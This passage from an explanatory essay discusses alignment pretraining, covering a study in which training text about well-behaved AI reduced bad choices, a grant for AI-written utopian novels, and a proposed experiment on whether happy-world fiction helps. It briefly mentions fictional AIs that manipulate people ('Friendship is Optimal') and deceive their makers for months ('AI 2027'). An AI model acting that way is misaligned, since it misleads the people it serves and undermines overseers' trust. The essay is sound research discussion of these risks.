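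Tice and colleagues found a much larger benefit in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. They then tested the models on situations where an AI could choose a good or a bad action. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training made the difference smaller but didn't remove it.

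This is encouraging, but the best current models are probably far larger than the ones tested, and choosing the right answer to a question is easier than behaving well during a long task. The models also learned from descriptions of how an AI acts, so neither experiment tested whether reading about a good future, such as a world without cancer or poverty, helps a model.

In 2025 Scott Alexander's grants programme gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce roughly five thousand novels in which AI behaves well and the future turns out wonderfully. That is about a dollar per novel, so AI would have to write them. Alexander had earlier suggested something similar as a joke.

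A model trained on stories with happy endings could still learn bad behavior from the AIs in them. In "Friendship is Optimal", the AI can manipulate people into accepting their happy ending, and the good ending of "AI 2027" includes an AI that deceives its makers for months. A bleak story about an AI that admits its mistakes could be better training text than either.

Researchers could test whether reading material set in happy worlds improves a model's behavior by training three copies of a small model. They would train the first on text about honest AIs in ordinary or unhappy worlds, the second on text about happy worlds where AI hardly appears, and the third on text about honest AIs in happy worlds. If the first and third copies behaved equally well and the second didn't improve, the happy worlds would have added nothing.
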